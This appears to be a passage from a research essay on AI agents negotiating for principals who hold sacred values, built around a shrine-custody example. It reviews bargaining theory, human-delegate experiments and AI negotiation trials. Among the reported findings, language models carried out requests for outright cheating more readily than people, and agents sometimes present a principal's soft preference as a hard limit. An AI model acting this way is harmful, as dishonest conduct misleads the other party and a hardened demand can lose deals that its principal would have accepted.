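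Such numbers may not exist for a lexicographic ranking. Suppose control can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a share of the opening hours, and money can also vary continuously. Each level of control then needs its own interval on the number line for ranking sums of money, and these intervals cannot overlap. But there are uncountably many levels of control, and the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals. Rizza (2015) shows that extended number systems can represent such rankings, so this limit applies only to ordinary numbers.

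If control of the shrine has only a few levels, ordinary numbers are enough to rank deals whose outcome is certain. With money capped at 50 points, a score sheet that gives 0 for no control, 51 for shared control and 102 for full control reproduces the ranking exactly. A sheet that gives 0, 500 and 1,000 does too, but Nash's formula can pick a different deal for each sheet. Neither sheet reproduces the ranking when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that maximised its average score would accept a small enough chance of losing the shrine in return for money.

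*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2008) notes that no well-known bargaining solution works from rankings alone, although rankings are easier to get from people than numbers. It proposes that each party rank its demands and give them up in sequence. South could then drop its claim to the car-park income before its claim to the keys, without having to say how much more the keys matter.

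Lexicographic preferences on both sides can also prevent any deal. In *Two-person Bargaining with Lexicographic Preferences*, Glycopantis (2019) considers two players dividing a dollar, each of whom cares first about how little the other gets and only then about their own share. Glycopantis applies a version of Nash's solution that uses objections and counter-objections and needs no utility numbers. The only solution gives both players nothing, though an arbitrator could give each 50 cents.

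These players are envious, which is different from holding something sacred. But if both shrine delegates ranked control first, no payment, including the side payments that Fearon recommends, could compensate either side for losing some control. The delegates could agree only on a deal that gave each side at least as much control as it expected without a deal.

If players may randomise, ordinary utilities guarantee an equilibrium in any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone. *On the Foundations of Game Theory* proves that such a game may have no equilibrium when the utilities are lexicographic. A delegate that chooses its strategy by computing an equilibrium could therefore fail because none exists.

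These results do not make lexicographic preferences irrational. *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* (Blume et al.) reports the argument that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

### When the worth of money depends on what it pays for

The ministers' judgement is an acceptance rule of a third kind. For deals with shared control, it is

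*V*(*x*) = 40 + 25*A* − 20*M*,

where *A* is 1 if North acknowledges South's claim and 0 otherwise, and *M* is 1 if North attaches money and 0 otherwise. The delegate accepts if *V*(*x*) is at least 55. When South keeps full control, the deduction does not apply and money counts as an ordinary gain.

The closest published formula comes from Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*. They start with an ordinary weighted sum and add a penalty:

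*V* = Σ *βₖxₖ* + *τI*.

Each *xₖ* is the change in one feature compared with the status quo, and *βₖ* is its weight. *I* is 1 if the option makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty *τ* should be negative. It applies to someone who risks a child's health to earn money, but not to someone who spends money on the child's health.

Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters whether they would support 16 versions of a road-building scheme. Each version raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. When a version lowered tax or travel time but raised injuries or deaths, respondents penalised it almost as heavily as a 20-minute increase in travel time. In the simplest model, the penalty was significant only in a one-tailed test, but it was clearer in models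 that allowed respondents to differ. The researchers assumed that respondents considered injuries and deaths sacred, without asking them whether they did.

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) found the same aversion in two Dutch experiments, on health insurance and organ transplants. In one of them, the amount people would pay to save a patient's life was about 3.5 times higher when estimated with an ordinary additive model than with the model that includes a penalty. An additive model has no term for dislike of the exchange itself, so this dislike shows up as a higher value on the life. A delegate that learned South's scores from South's past refusals could make a similar error, concluding that the shrine has a very high price and waiting for North to offer that price.

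The penalty also varied widely between people, and some groups showed little sign of it, so a delegate cannot assume that the population average applies to its own principal.

Under Chorus and colleagues' formula, a sacred thing can still have a price, because the penalty is fixed while money keeps its ordinary worth. In the shrine example, money worth 50 points and a penalty of 70 would produce the ministers' deduction of 20. But a sum worth 85 points would raise shared control to 40 + 85 − 70 = 55, and the delegate would sell. Some taboos may work this way. Chorus and colleagues mention a study of organ donation in which a payment made people less willing to donate, but a much larger payment made them more willing. If South's ministers would refuse any sum, the penalty must grow at least as fast as the worth of the money.

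The delegate also has to judge what a payment would mean to its principal. Chorus and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Zaal and colleagues in which people reacted very negatively to an offer of money for accepting a hazardous facility in their neighbourhood. They were much more receptive when told that the community could use the money to make local traffic safer. Similarly, South might accept a contribution to the altar's repair but resent the same amount in cash. Sarker and colleagues note that earlier negotiating programs treated offers as points in a fixed space of utilities, which could not represent such differences in wording. A language model can read the wording, though it may misjudge how South's public would take it.

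### Do the numbers put a price on the shrine?

Each of these formulas puts the shrine and money on the same scale, which might seem to be what the ministers refuse to do. Some sceptics about sacred values also think such a scale implies a price. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who wrote in 1998 that "truly sacred values cannot exist" because, by the definition of a utility function, everyone has a price.

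Under the ministers' rule, control has no price, because no sum would make them willing to give it up. Adding money only lowers the worth of a deal that gives up control. The numbers only separate the deals the ministers would sign from those they would not. Changing 65 to 1,000 and 20 to −1,000 would not change which deals the delegate accepts. Thompson's conclusion follows only if we also assume that enough money can make up for any loss.

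For the same reason, the delegate's brief should say that the rule decides only which deals to accept. Shared control with an acknowledgement scores 10 points more than no deal, but this does not mean that South would give up 10 points' worth of something else. The average of 65 and 20 also does not measure how South would value a gamble between those two deals. A delegate told to maximise its score could make both mistakes.

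A score sheet could also cause offence if it leaked. Tetlock and colleagues found that people resent someone who even considers a forbidden exchange, and a document rating the shrine at 60 points and money at 50 looks like proof that the ministers did so. South's ministers could avoid this by writing their verdicts in words instead of points. They might tell the delegate to refuse any payment for the keys and to report any offer that combines shared keys with an acknowledgement.

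### Finding out what the principal would accept

All these rules depend on knowing what the principal would accept. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues identify accurately representing the user as a main obstacle for negotiating agents. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) argues that even an AI agent with no preferences of its own may act against its principal's wishes, because people cannot fully articulate what they want. It compares agents that follow people's written instructions with agents that learn from people's past choices.

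Past choices may reveal little about a sacred value. If South has only ever received offers of money and has refused them all, its refusals fit both a sacred value and a very high price. They also cannot show how South would respond to an acknowledgement that North has never offered.

Written instructions have a different weakness, because people may leave out a limit that seems too obvious to mention. South's ministers might describe the car park in detail but never write that nobody may move the rock, because they can't imagine anyone suggesting it. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, a score of 0 means that a party is neutral on an issue, and a delegate could treat the unmentioned rock the same way and give it up first. The principal can't count on the delegate to notice the gap, either. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with incomplete instructions, reports that unclear constraints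 weaken compliance and that agents seldom ask for clarification when constraints are missing.

Principals may also exaggerate. Sheikh and colleagues' respondents refused to sell most of their positions, so a minister may well write "never" about the car park too. The delegate may then exaggerate further by telling the other side that the principal's soft preference is a hard constraint, which *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls "preference hardening". This can be an effective bluff, but it becomes hardening in the sense used here if it loses a deal the principal would have accepted.

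Each unnecessary red line also removes possible deals. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, only about 55 of the 720 deals satisfy enough parties to pass. If those deals are spread evenly across the options, a party that insists on one option for a four-option issue leaves about 14 of them, and a second such demand leaves three or four.

Sometimes the principal does not know its limits until it sees an offer. Tirole and Bénabou argue in *Identity, Dignity and Taboos* that people are sometimes unsure of their deep values and infer them from their past choices. South's ministers might sincerely say that they would never share the shrine, and not realize that they could until North acknowledges their claim to it. Their brief would be an honest record of what they believed, but it would still lead the delegate to refuse the offer.

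One remedy is for the agent to question its principal during the talks. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, by Baarslag and Gerding, proposes that the agent decide at every stage how much more to ask, given that each question is a burden on the principal. Once an offer has been made, the agent needs the principal's judgment on only that package, not on all 720. Besides tiring the principal, though, a question about a sacred value can offend it or make it more committed to its demand.

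The principal may even refuse to answer. In *Over My Dead Body*, Bénabou and Tirole model bargainers who can break off talks that could have benefited both sides in order to protect their self-esteem. A minister asked how much money would make up for losing the keys might end the conversation for a similar reason. The delegate would do better to ask whether South could share the keys if North first acknowledged South's claim, because the minister could answer without naming a price.

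## Do human delegates bargain harder than the people who send them?

A brief that South's ministers cannot change may lose them a good agreement, but it may also win them a better one. If North knows that South's delegate has no power to share the keys, North must either drop its claim to them or leave without a deal. Negotiators used human delegates this way long before AI, and economists have studied when it works. In their experiments, some delegates lose deals that would have benefited their principals, while others offer more than the principals would have offered themselves.

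### A brief that nobody can change

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks who gives way when both parties would accept any deal within the bargaining range. Each will concede if it believes the other won't. A party can therefore gain by giving up its freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows it has done so.

Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

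A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. Suppose a company's board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, asking the agent for more is pointless. A delegate may also have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

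Public opinion can also keep a negotiator from making concessions. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that they would lose their posts if they accepted less. National representatives make public statements that would make any later concession look like appeasement, and the same public may have to ratify the deal.

The other side may get around these commitments by negotiating with someone else. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Similarly, North could bypass South's delegate and telephone the ministers. The red line holds only if the ministers are hard to reach or have a reason not to answer.

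To North, a tactical red line looks much like a sacred value. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person, and a rigid brief is one way to overcome that difficulty. If the tactic fails and the talks collapse, the result is still hardening, even though the delegate obeyed its brief and the ministers' gamble may have been reasonable at the time.

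### Two delegates who each demand 60

Both sides can use the tactic. Suppose two parties, A and B, must split 100, and each gets 20 if they fail to agree. Each can send either a flexible delegate or a rigid one who is forbidden to accept less than 60. Two flexible delegates split the sum evenly, and a flexible delegate gives way to a rigid one. The table shows what A and B get, in that order.

| | B's delegate is flexible | B's delegate must get 60 |
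|---|---|---|
| A's delegate is flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A's delegate must get 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

Two rigid delegates together need 120 but have only 100 to divide, so they reach no deal. Each party ends up with 20, although each would have accepted 50.

This can happen even when both parties are sensible. A rigid brief earns 60 instead of 50 against a flexible opponent, but 20 instead of 40 against a rigid one. Each party therefore wants to be rigid only if the other is flexible, and if they write their briefs at the same time, neither knows which kind to write. Schelling makes the same point about bargainers who send binding offers by letter, since each may have signed before the other's letter arrives.

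Suppose each party writes a rigid brief with probability *q*. A rigid brief earns 20*q* + 60(1 − *q*) on average, and a flexible one earns 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*). These averages are equal when *q* is one third. At that rate, the talks fail in one case in nine, and each party averages about 46.7, less than the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible. If failing to reach a deal were worth 0 instead of 20, *q* would drop to one fifth and the talks would fail in one case in 25.

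In practice, parties can often break a commitment if they accept a penalty. If each party lost 5 to embarrassment by retreating from 60, an even split would still leave each with 45. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models concessions that carry such penalties. Bargainers in the model who are familiar with each other agree at once, though it also has equilibria in which agreement comes late.

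A party that backs down on a sacred value suffers much more than embarrassment. Two governments that both consider the keys sacred would always end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, with or without delegates.

### Why the other side has to see the contract

Strategic delegation is economists' term for using delegates to change an opponent's behaviour. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove that if each player hires an agent and everyone knows the terms of the agents' contracts, delegation can produce any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. With the right contracts, that outcome is the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats.

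Suppose, for example, that A and B each pay their delegate a fee only for securing at least 50. If A raises its delegate's target to 60, A gains nothing, because B's delegate would still earn no fee for accepting less than 50. By the same logic, targets of 60 and 40 would sustain a 60–40 split. Because visible contracts can support a fair compromise as well as a lopsided one, the theory does not predict that delegates will be tougher than their principals.

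*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) begins from the economist Michael Katz's 1991 result that, if outsiders cannot see the delegates' contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. An opponent cannot respond to a contract it never sees, and a claim to have written a tough one is not credible by itself.

Koçkesen and Ok then show that a secret contract may still have some effect. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will take $1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. If the responder instead hires a delegate whose contract pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, a proposer who can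 read that contract makes the high offer.

If the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract, the better offer depends on how likely the proposer thinks it is that the contract is tough. Call that probability *t*. The low offer earns 5(1 − *t*) dollars on average, while the high offer earns a certain $1, so the high offer is better once *t* exceeds four fifths. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a sensible proposer would put *t* at least that high, because hiring a delegate costs money and nobody would pay for one who accepts $1.

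That argument works less well for an AI delegate. A government might use one because it is cheaper or faster than a diplomat, or because it can read 10,000 pages of land records overnight. North would then learn little about South's brief from South's decision to send one. South would have to show North the brief and convince North that the delegate was following only that brief.

### A delegate who knows more and wants something else

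The delegates discussed so far only carry out orders, but human delegates often know more about a deal than their principals do and want something slightly different from it. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a president who can negotiate with a foreign power in person or send a diplomat. The foreign power makes all the offers. The diplomat knows what the agreement would cost to carry out, while the president does not, and the diplomat gains from a deal only by being the one who makes it.

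Suppose the agreement is worth 1 in total and *x* is the share offered to the president's side. The diplomat gets *x* − *c* from signing, and the president gets *x* − *k*(*c*), where *c* and *k*(*c*) are the burdens the agreement places on the diplomat and the president. If *c* is 0.3 and *k*(*c*) is 0.4, an offer of 0.35 gives the diplomat 0.05 and leaves the president worse off by 0.05. This is trading away, because the diplomat would gain by signing a deal that the president, knowing the burdens, would reject.

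In Kosterina's equilibria, delegates accept lower offers than the president would in the same situation. They make up for it by signing only when the cost is low enough, whereas a president who cannot see the cost will sometimes sign an expensive agreement. On balance, delegation can benefit the president, but only early in the talks. Kosterina infers that if negotiations drag on, the principal gains nothing from the delegate during that time.

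The delay comes partly from the president's freedom to step in, which gives the foreign power a reason to stall. The foreign power can make an offer the diplomat would accept or wait for a chance to deal with the president directly, and in a slow equilibrium it is indifferent between the two. Kosterina also finds that in these slow equilibria the foreign power does better when the diplomat's interests are closer to the president's, so a perfectly loyal delegate is not always the best one to send.

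Kosterina applies the model to Iran's nuclear talks. The talks made little progress while the negotiators' preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's. Then Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013 and appointed Javad Zarif foreign minister, and Iran signed a deal in 2015. The sequence fits the model, but it is weak support because it is a single case and much else also changed.

The model assumes that the delegate has the crucial knowledge, but in the shrine case the ministers have it. South's delegate may know more than the ministers about the cost of policing a shared gate, while the ministers know better which terms their people would consider a betrayal. A delegate could therefore judge every practical cost correctly and still sign an agreement the people would not forgive.

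### Experiments with human delegates

People who bargain face to face in a laboratory usually reach an efficient deal, but real negotiations often break down. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suspected that agents explain the difference, because principals rarely meet in person outside the laboratory. They compared face-to-face bargaining with bargaining through agents and found substantially more inefficiency with agents. Because the experiment was about money, losing a deal that would have paid both principals is a clear case of hardening.

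Delegates may bargain harder partly because of how principals choose them. In *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining* (Hagmann and Feiler, 2020), principals picked agents who were too aggressive, so the chosen agents held more polarised views than the pool they came from. Both sides did worse than with randomly assigned agents, and either could have done better by picking someone milder. A government that can choose between several AI models, or write "be a ruthless negotiator" in the brief, will face the same temptation to make its delegate too aggressive.

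People do not always choose the tougher option. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. Theory predicted that owners would offer a bonus for sales, which would have made a manager more aggressive, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory assumed, so committing to a more aggressive manager was not profitable.

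Other experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers kept a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment cannot explain this, since a proposer in this game already makes a single final offer. Responders may have accepted less because refusing would also hurt the delegate. Responders who used a delegate did worse if the proposer could not observe the arrangement, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a harsh offer.

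*Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite for proposers. When principals had to hire an agent from a competitive market, the offers were significantly more generous than those principals made themselves. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the responder's power to refuse and on the form of the agent's contract. For example, an agent who gets nothing if the talks fail has a reason to make an offer that the other side will surely accept.

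Estate agents' fees can have this effect outside the laboratory. An agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price earns only $150 from holding out for another $10,000. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. The agents' own houses sold for about 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. Agents were evidently less willing to wait for a better price when selling for a client.

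Lawyers who bill by the hour have the opposite incentive. Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents*, quote the complaint that cases settle late because lawyers, who gain from litigation, are in control. In New Jersey wage arbitrations, each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, even though the two sides together were worse off when both did.

Elected representatives also have to please a group. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (2009) models a group, such as a union's members, that elects someone to bargain for it. In the model, severe inefficiency comes from the relationship between the group and its representative, not from what the two bargainers hide from each other. Schelling's union officials fit this pattern, since they can lose their posts for signing a deal that would have served their members.

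### Choosing a cooperative delegate

Gilson and Mnookin also suggest that lawyers can make peace easier. A client who distrusts the other side might hire a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating. The lawyer would lose that reputation by cheating, so the other side can infer from the choice that cooperation is safe.

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested this idea on 86 Harvard law students who played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If both cooperated, each earned $5, and if both defected, each earned $3. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the cooperator $1. Each student chose a "lawyer" who would play ten rounds by always cooperating, always defecting, or following a mixture the student specified.

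When 40 students made a final choice of lawyer, only 17.5 per cent picked the cooperative one. The other 46 could switch if they had picked the cooperative lawyer and then faced a different kind, and 76.1 per cent of them picked the cooperative lawyer. Being able to switch made it safe to try cooperation. It also made defection less attractive, because an opponent could respond by switching.

Croson and Mnookin report that cooperative moves rose from 39 to 80.4 per cent, but the higher figure is based on the students' first choices of lawyer. All nine students who faced an uncooperative lawyer switched lawyers. Counting their replacements lowers the figure to about 64 per cent, which is still a large increase.

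The "lawyers" in this experiment were fixed rules for playing ten rounds, not people, so the results are more relevant to software than to the legal profession. The students knew exactly how each lawyer would behave. A real client has only a reputation to go on, and usually cannot change lawyers for free after seeing whom the other side has hired. When principals do know how delegates will behave and can switch freely, they can reach a result through delegates that they fail to reach when they cannot adjust to each other's choice. This comes close to moderation.

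### Giving instructions to a machine

People may also want different things when they act through a machine. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had some participants play bargaining games directly and others program an agent to play for them (*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, 2018). Those who programmed an agent made fairer offers and were less likely to accept unfair ones. In a longer negotiation, they also reached fewer agreements with unfair opponents.

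The researchers attribute the change to planning. Someone who programs an agent has to decide in advance how it should respond to many possible offers, and so thinks about general rules and the other side's position. In one experiment, participants made fairer decisions when they planned their responses, even with no agent involved.

A fairer rule can therefore lead to more refusals. South's ministers might write a generous opening offer into the brief because they have considered how the pilgrims see the matter. They might equally write "no shared custody" as a general principle, which would harden their demand into a red line.

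People can also lower their standards when they don't carry out an act themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. Fewer than one in five were honest when they only set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them favour profit without writing down a lie.

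A vague brief could give ministers the same cover for a taboo trade-off. A minister who could never write "sell the keys for two billion dollars" might write "get the best overall outcome for the country" and leave the delegate to work out what that permits. The minister could then blame the machine for the sale. It would be hard to tell whether the delegate had traded away the minister's demand or done what the minister secretly wanted, because the minister might sincerely reject the deal in public and still have hoped for it. The die-roll experiments involved small sums and no sacred values, so this is a guess about how officials would behave.

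Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models responded to written instructions. Principals did not consistently ask machines for more cheating than people, but the models of the time were far more likely than people to carry out a request for outright cheating. Human delegates sometimes refuse an order that offends them, and a principal who gave a rash order may later be glad they did. A machine that obeys more readily offers less protection against rash instructions, whether they are to sell the shrine or never to discuss it.

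People are also reluctant to give up control completely. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate by 44 to 19 per cent, although only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's joint gains.

### What carries over to an AI delegate

Much of what leads human delegates to depart from their principals' wishes is personal. For example, a diplomat fears being accused of appeasement, and an estate agent wants the commission. An AI delegate has no career and no voters, so the experiments on agents' fees and elected representatives do not transfer directly. If the advantage that Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers had came from sympathy for the delegate, it does not transfer directly either, because North can refuse a machine's offer without costing anybody a fee.

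Training could create similar pressures, because the behaviour a provider rewards while training a model shapes what the model does later. If the rewards favour completed tasks, a delegate may treat a signed agreement as success in itself, much as an agent paid by commission would. If they favour strict obedience, it may hold to a non-negotiable demand as stubbornly as Schelling's agent with the absent board. We cannot tell from the human experiments which tendency is stronger in a given model.

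AI delegates also don't get tired, whereas human negotiators sometimes settle so they can go home. An AI could repeat the same refusal for months with almost no harm to itself, while South's police kept breaking up brawls at the gate. Unless the brief gives the delegate a reason to care about delay, the principal bears all the harm from it.

An AI delegate also commits its principals less firmly than a human envoy in a distant capital, because South's ministers can rewrite its instructions in seconds and North knows it. For a red line to work as a tactic, the ministers have to lock it in a way North can check, but then they can't correct it if an unexpected apology arrives.

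Perhaps the largest difference is that one model can represent thousands of principals at once. Schelling notes that a union that deals with many plants can stake its reputation on each negotiation, because a concession in one would weaken it in the others. Copies of a model similarly share a reputation. If one opponent finds wording that makes the model give up a red line, others can try it on every copy.

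Both governments might use the same model. In the example with 100 to divide, each party independently wrote a rigid brief a third of the time, so talks failed in one case out of nine. If two copies of a model set their own demands and were rigid in the same third of cases, talks would fail in one case out of three. Two copies that always proposed 50 would always settle, but they would never agree if both always opened at 60 and refused to move. Each government could check for such habits beforehand by running the model against itself, a test it can't run on a diplomat.

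## Do AI agents take over their principals' values or bring their own?

If South tests its delegate against a copy and the talks fail too often, the ministers still need to know why. The problem may be in the brief, which they can rewrite, or in the model, in which case every government that uses the model has the same problem, whatever its people hold sacred. Two experiments with buying and selling have seemingly conflicting results about which matters more.

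### One car, many sets of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 for the two sides to share. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 their agents won, and a failed negotiation earned nothing.

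Everyone therefore had the same goal, yet the agents' results depended heavily on who had written their instructions. If the agents had simply pursued that goal, they would have done about equally well, apart from the randomness in how a model produces text. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63 per cent of the variation in results. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. According to a summary by the software vendor Ellmo (2026), the agents' results varied 16.5 per cent more than those of people who negotiated the same sale themselves, and the agents split the surplus evenly only 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for people.

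The agents in this experiment were not copies of their principals, either. Imas and colleagues report that people's gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect to the one they had in face-to-face bargaining. Some people were also much better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goal, a skill the researchers call "machine fluency".

Because everyone in the experiment had the same goal, differences in values cannot explain these results. The agents picked up their principals' skill, assumptions and habits of expression. So two ministers who cared equally about the keys could end up with different treaties because one wrote a better brief.

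### A market of real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees, who each received $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed the employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped each agent's instructions, and the agents then traded on an office chat channel without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

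Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. The same owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

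Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it described tipping its hat and wiping away tears while it haggled over a bike.

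### Price, tone and task

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they measure the effects of different instructions. An asking price is also an instruction, and Anthropic removed its effect to isolate aggressiveness. The 63 per cent in the car experiment covers everything in the text, including any opening offers, limits and rules for concessions. Both results would make sense if agents act on the numbers and rules in a brief but gain little from being told to be tough. In that case, "refuse any payment for the keys" would do more for South than "be firm about the shrine".

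Anthropic's result for tone is also imprecise. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, with a P value of 0.778. Those figures imply that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so aggressive instructions might have saved buyers as much as the better model did. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but employees chose their own instructions, so those who gave aggressive ones may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

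The tasks also differed. The car negotiators were bargaining over one valuable item, and they had a cash bonus and unlimited practice. Anthropic's employees were trading things like ping-pong balls and old bikes with coworkers, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. A government would put at least as much effort into instructing its agent as the car negotiators did, so their result may be the better guide to how much the wording of the instructions matters.

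The experiments also give conflicting results on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the car negotiations. Other studies support Anthropic's finding that the model matters. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain over real consumer products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker sellers in that study lost up to 14 per cent of their profit compared with negotiations between equals. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the researchers reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. The results may differ because a small model bargains much worse than a large one, while two strong models bargain about equally well.

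People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice the difference. In Project Deal, employees rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 on average when Opus had made them and 4.06 when Haiku had, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. South's ministers would certainly notice if their delegate gave up the keys, but they might not notice that a more capable delegate would also have won an apology.

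### What an agent learns from past choices

In Project Deal, one employee's agent worked out his taste from a short interview, then bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, apparently having missed that he had it. In Project Swap, Claude chatted with each employee for about five minutes, and their agent then ranked ten books for them. The agents put 61 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the employees did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

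A delegate in a sacred dispute has to know what its principal chose and why. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models look for the reason. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The preferred tool always reflected the same moral value and had the same surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. These choices fit a user who cares about avoiding harm just as well as one who likes formal prose.

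The researchers then swapped the surface features. The model had to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm and writes informally, or one that promotes justice and writes formally. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value:

generalisation rate = predictions that follow the value ÷ all predictions.

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5.

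The nine models scored 0.30 on average, so they followed the surface feature rather than the underlying value in about seven out of ten predictions. Every model scored below 0.5, the level expected from chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the underlying value raised the scores, but they stayed below chance. Each model answered 12,000 questions on subjects such as health care, law and finance, too many for bad luck to explain the result.

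South's record could mislead a delegate in the same way. Suppose South has refused every cash offer for the shrine, all of which came from North's finance ministry. It has accepted several small arrangements that recognised its claim, all delivered by a bishop. This record fits a principal that wants recognition, but it also fits one that trusts bishops. If South wants recognition but its delegate has learned to trust bishops, the delegate will trade the demand away when a bishop offers two billion dollars for the keys, and will harden it by refusing an apology from the finance minister.

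The benchmark is deliberately hard, because the user's choices cannot show which explanation is right. A low score reflects what a model assumes when the evidence is evenly balanced, and is not strictly a reasoning error. People would probably assume that a user cares more about harm than about formal prose, since participants in the validation studies could reliably tell the deep values from the shallow preferences. A real delegate would have a written brief and could ask questions. The results are most worrying for an agent that has to infer South's limits from the record alone.

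### How models choose when something is sacred

A delegate with no clear instruction on a point has to rely on its model's default behavior. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu examined this default in *Crocodile Tears*, a study for Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. In April 2025 they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 the dilemmas that Hanselmann and Tanner had used with people. Each model took the test 15 times, facing one taboo, one tragic and one routine trade-off each time. It rated the difficulty of each decision and marked its choice on a sliding scale between the two options.

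In the taboo trade-offs, all four models chose the sacred option every time. They rated these choices by far the easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.30, compared with 4.69 for tragic choices and 4.93 for routine ones. Hanselmann and Tanner's human participants, by contrast, found tragic choices harder than routine ones. Only 40 per cent of the models' trials followed the human order, but the share was 87 per cent for GPT-4o and 7 per cent for Claude.

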